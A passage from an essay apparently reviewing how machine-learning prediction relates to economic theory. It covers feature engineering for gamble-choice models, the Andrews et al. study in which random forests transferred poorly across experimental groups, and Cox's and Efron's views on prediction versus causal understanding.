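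Theory can improve algorithms in turn. Ori Plonsky and several co-authors trained algorithms to predict choices between two gambles. Liang reports that giving the algorithms simple summaries, such as the difference in average payout, cut the mean squared error by over 70%, and that adding features from psychological research cut it by a further 37%. The algorithms could in principle have derived all of these from the prizes and probabilities, but they would have needed far more data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a neural network on artificial data from an economic model of option prices, then adjusts it to real data. This network predicted substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained on real data alone.

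### Prediction as an aim in its own right

In these uses, prediction serves theory. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, wants economists to recognise accurate prediction as a scientific aim in itself, alongside theory and causal analysis. He draws on Friedman, Shmueli and Breiman, and reviews applications from nowcasting to tax enforcement, where authorities use algorithms to find likely evaders.

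The applications show that prediction is useful, which few economists would deny, but they give weaker support to the idea that accuracy is a scientific aim in itself. Several also depend on causal knowledge. For example, Pereira counts better targeting of job programmes among prediction's achievements, but a ministry that gives places to the jobseekers at highest risk may be choosing the people it can help least. One of his best examples, a minimum-wage study, used machine learning to predict which workers the policy would affect as a step towards a causal estimate. Pereira himself says that prediction should complement causal work and accepts that accurate forecasts may not be enough to design good policy.

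Mullainathan made a broader proposal in his 2025 lecture on economics in the age of algorithms. He argued that algorithms offer new empirical methods, make new kinds of intervention possible, and require changes to the foundations of economic theory. For instance, a theory of bail decisions might now have to explain how a judge uses a risk score as well as how the judge reads a case file. Even economists who never fit a predictive algorithm therefore have a reason to study them.

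### Moving a rule to a new setting

Economists often need a prediction for a place where they have no data. For example, a bank may want to know how many people in one Indian village will take out small loans when it has records only from other villages. Many economists expect a theory to transfer to new places better than an algorithm does, and Andrews and colleagues tested this.

Two models can fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions about a new case. Suppose someone values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory fits this by assuming that the person strongly dislikes risk. A decision tree fits it equally well by predicting 3 dollars for every gamble. For a new gamble that pays 20 dollars with a probability of one tenth and 10 dollars otherwise, the theory predicts a value just under 11 dollars. The tree still predicts 3,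 although the gamble can't pay less than 10.

They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 experimental papers. When they fitted and tested each method within one group, the random forest beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44. They then fitted each method to one group, used it to predict another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the second group. The random forest often predicted the second group well, but its worst predictions were much worse than prospect theory's. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest and from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory.

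The forests predicted poorly mainly because the gambles were unfamiliar, rather than because the people were. In one of the papers, people in 30 countries faced almost exactly the same 27 gambles. Among those groups, the forest's errors in a new country were about as large as those of prospect theory. By contrast, three of the 44 groups saw only one pair of prizes, with varying probabilities. When predicting other groups, forests fitted to those three made errors about 5.5 times as large as prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for forests fitted to the remaining groups. The forest's disadvantage shrank when it was fitted to three groups instead of one.

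An ordinary hold-out test would not have revealed how poorly the algorithms predicted in other groups. Tuning them by cross-validation within one group made their predictions in other groups worse, so Andrews and colleagues kept the default settings.

This evidence covers only one kind of decision and two kinds of algorithm (the other, kernel regression, also transferred poorly). Liang also cites a 2019 study by Michael Gechter and co-authors, in which economic models gave better recommendations than black-box methods for cash-transfer programmes in new places. But the rules that predict village wealth from satellite images worked well in African countries whose data weren't used to fit them. Roofs and roads probably look similar enough across borders that the images used for fitting include most of what appears in a new country. Before a ministry applies a rule somewhere new, it should check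 whether the cases there resemble those used to fit the rule. Records of jobseekers in cities, for example, may include hardly any farm workers, and adding more city records won't fix that.

Liang has the same worry about using language models in place of people in economic experiments. In several well-known games, the models' answers resemble typical human answers but vary much less. A theory's predictions in different games are connected by its logic, but there is no guarantee that a language model's answers are. Its success in familiar games is therefore weak evidence that it would predict the results of a new experiment.

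### Changed policies and unknown mechanisms

A new policy also creates a new setting, and prediction is harder there because people may change their behaviour in response, as Lucas warned. In his reply to Breiman, Cox accepted that a black box could be the better choice when conditions stay much the same, and gave short-term economic forecasting as a likely example. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions very different from those in the data. For example, he asked what would happen to the number of cancer cases in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of how X-rays cause cancer.

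Economic models can't automatically be trusted here either, since their assumptions about behaviour may be wrong. Andrews and colleagues mention Daniel McFadden's prediction, published in 1974, of demand for the San Francisco area's new rail system. Andrews and colleagues' method could measure how reliable such predictions are if economists collected many pairs of datasets, with one from before a policy change and one from after. Economists could then compare theories and algorithms on the task for which they most often prefer theories.

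The remaining objection is that people may learn nothing from a rule even if it keeps working. Liang compares a model that predicts which countries will escape poverty with one that identifies how countries do so. Only the second helps a government whose country is predicted to stay poor. Efron similarly wrote in his reply to Breiman that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but that most statistical studies ultimately aim to identify causes.

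But economists can fit a readable theory without learning the mechanism. Reguly and colleagues warn that models that fit equally well can imply very different explanations and policies. Expected utility theory and the one-line decision tree both fitted the first gamble perfectly, and more data on that gamble could not have shown which was closer to the truth. The second gamble helped distinguish them because they predicted different answers to it.
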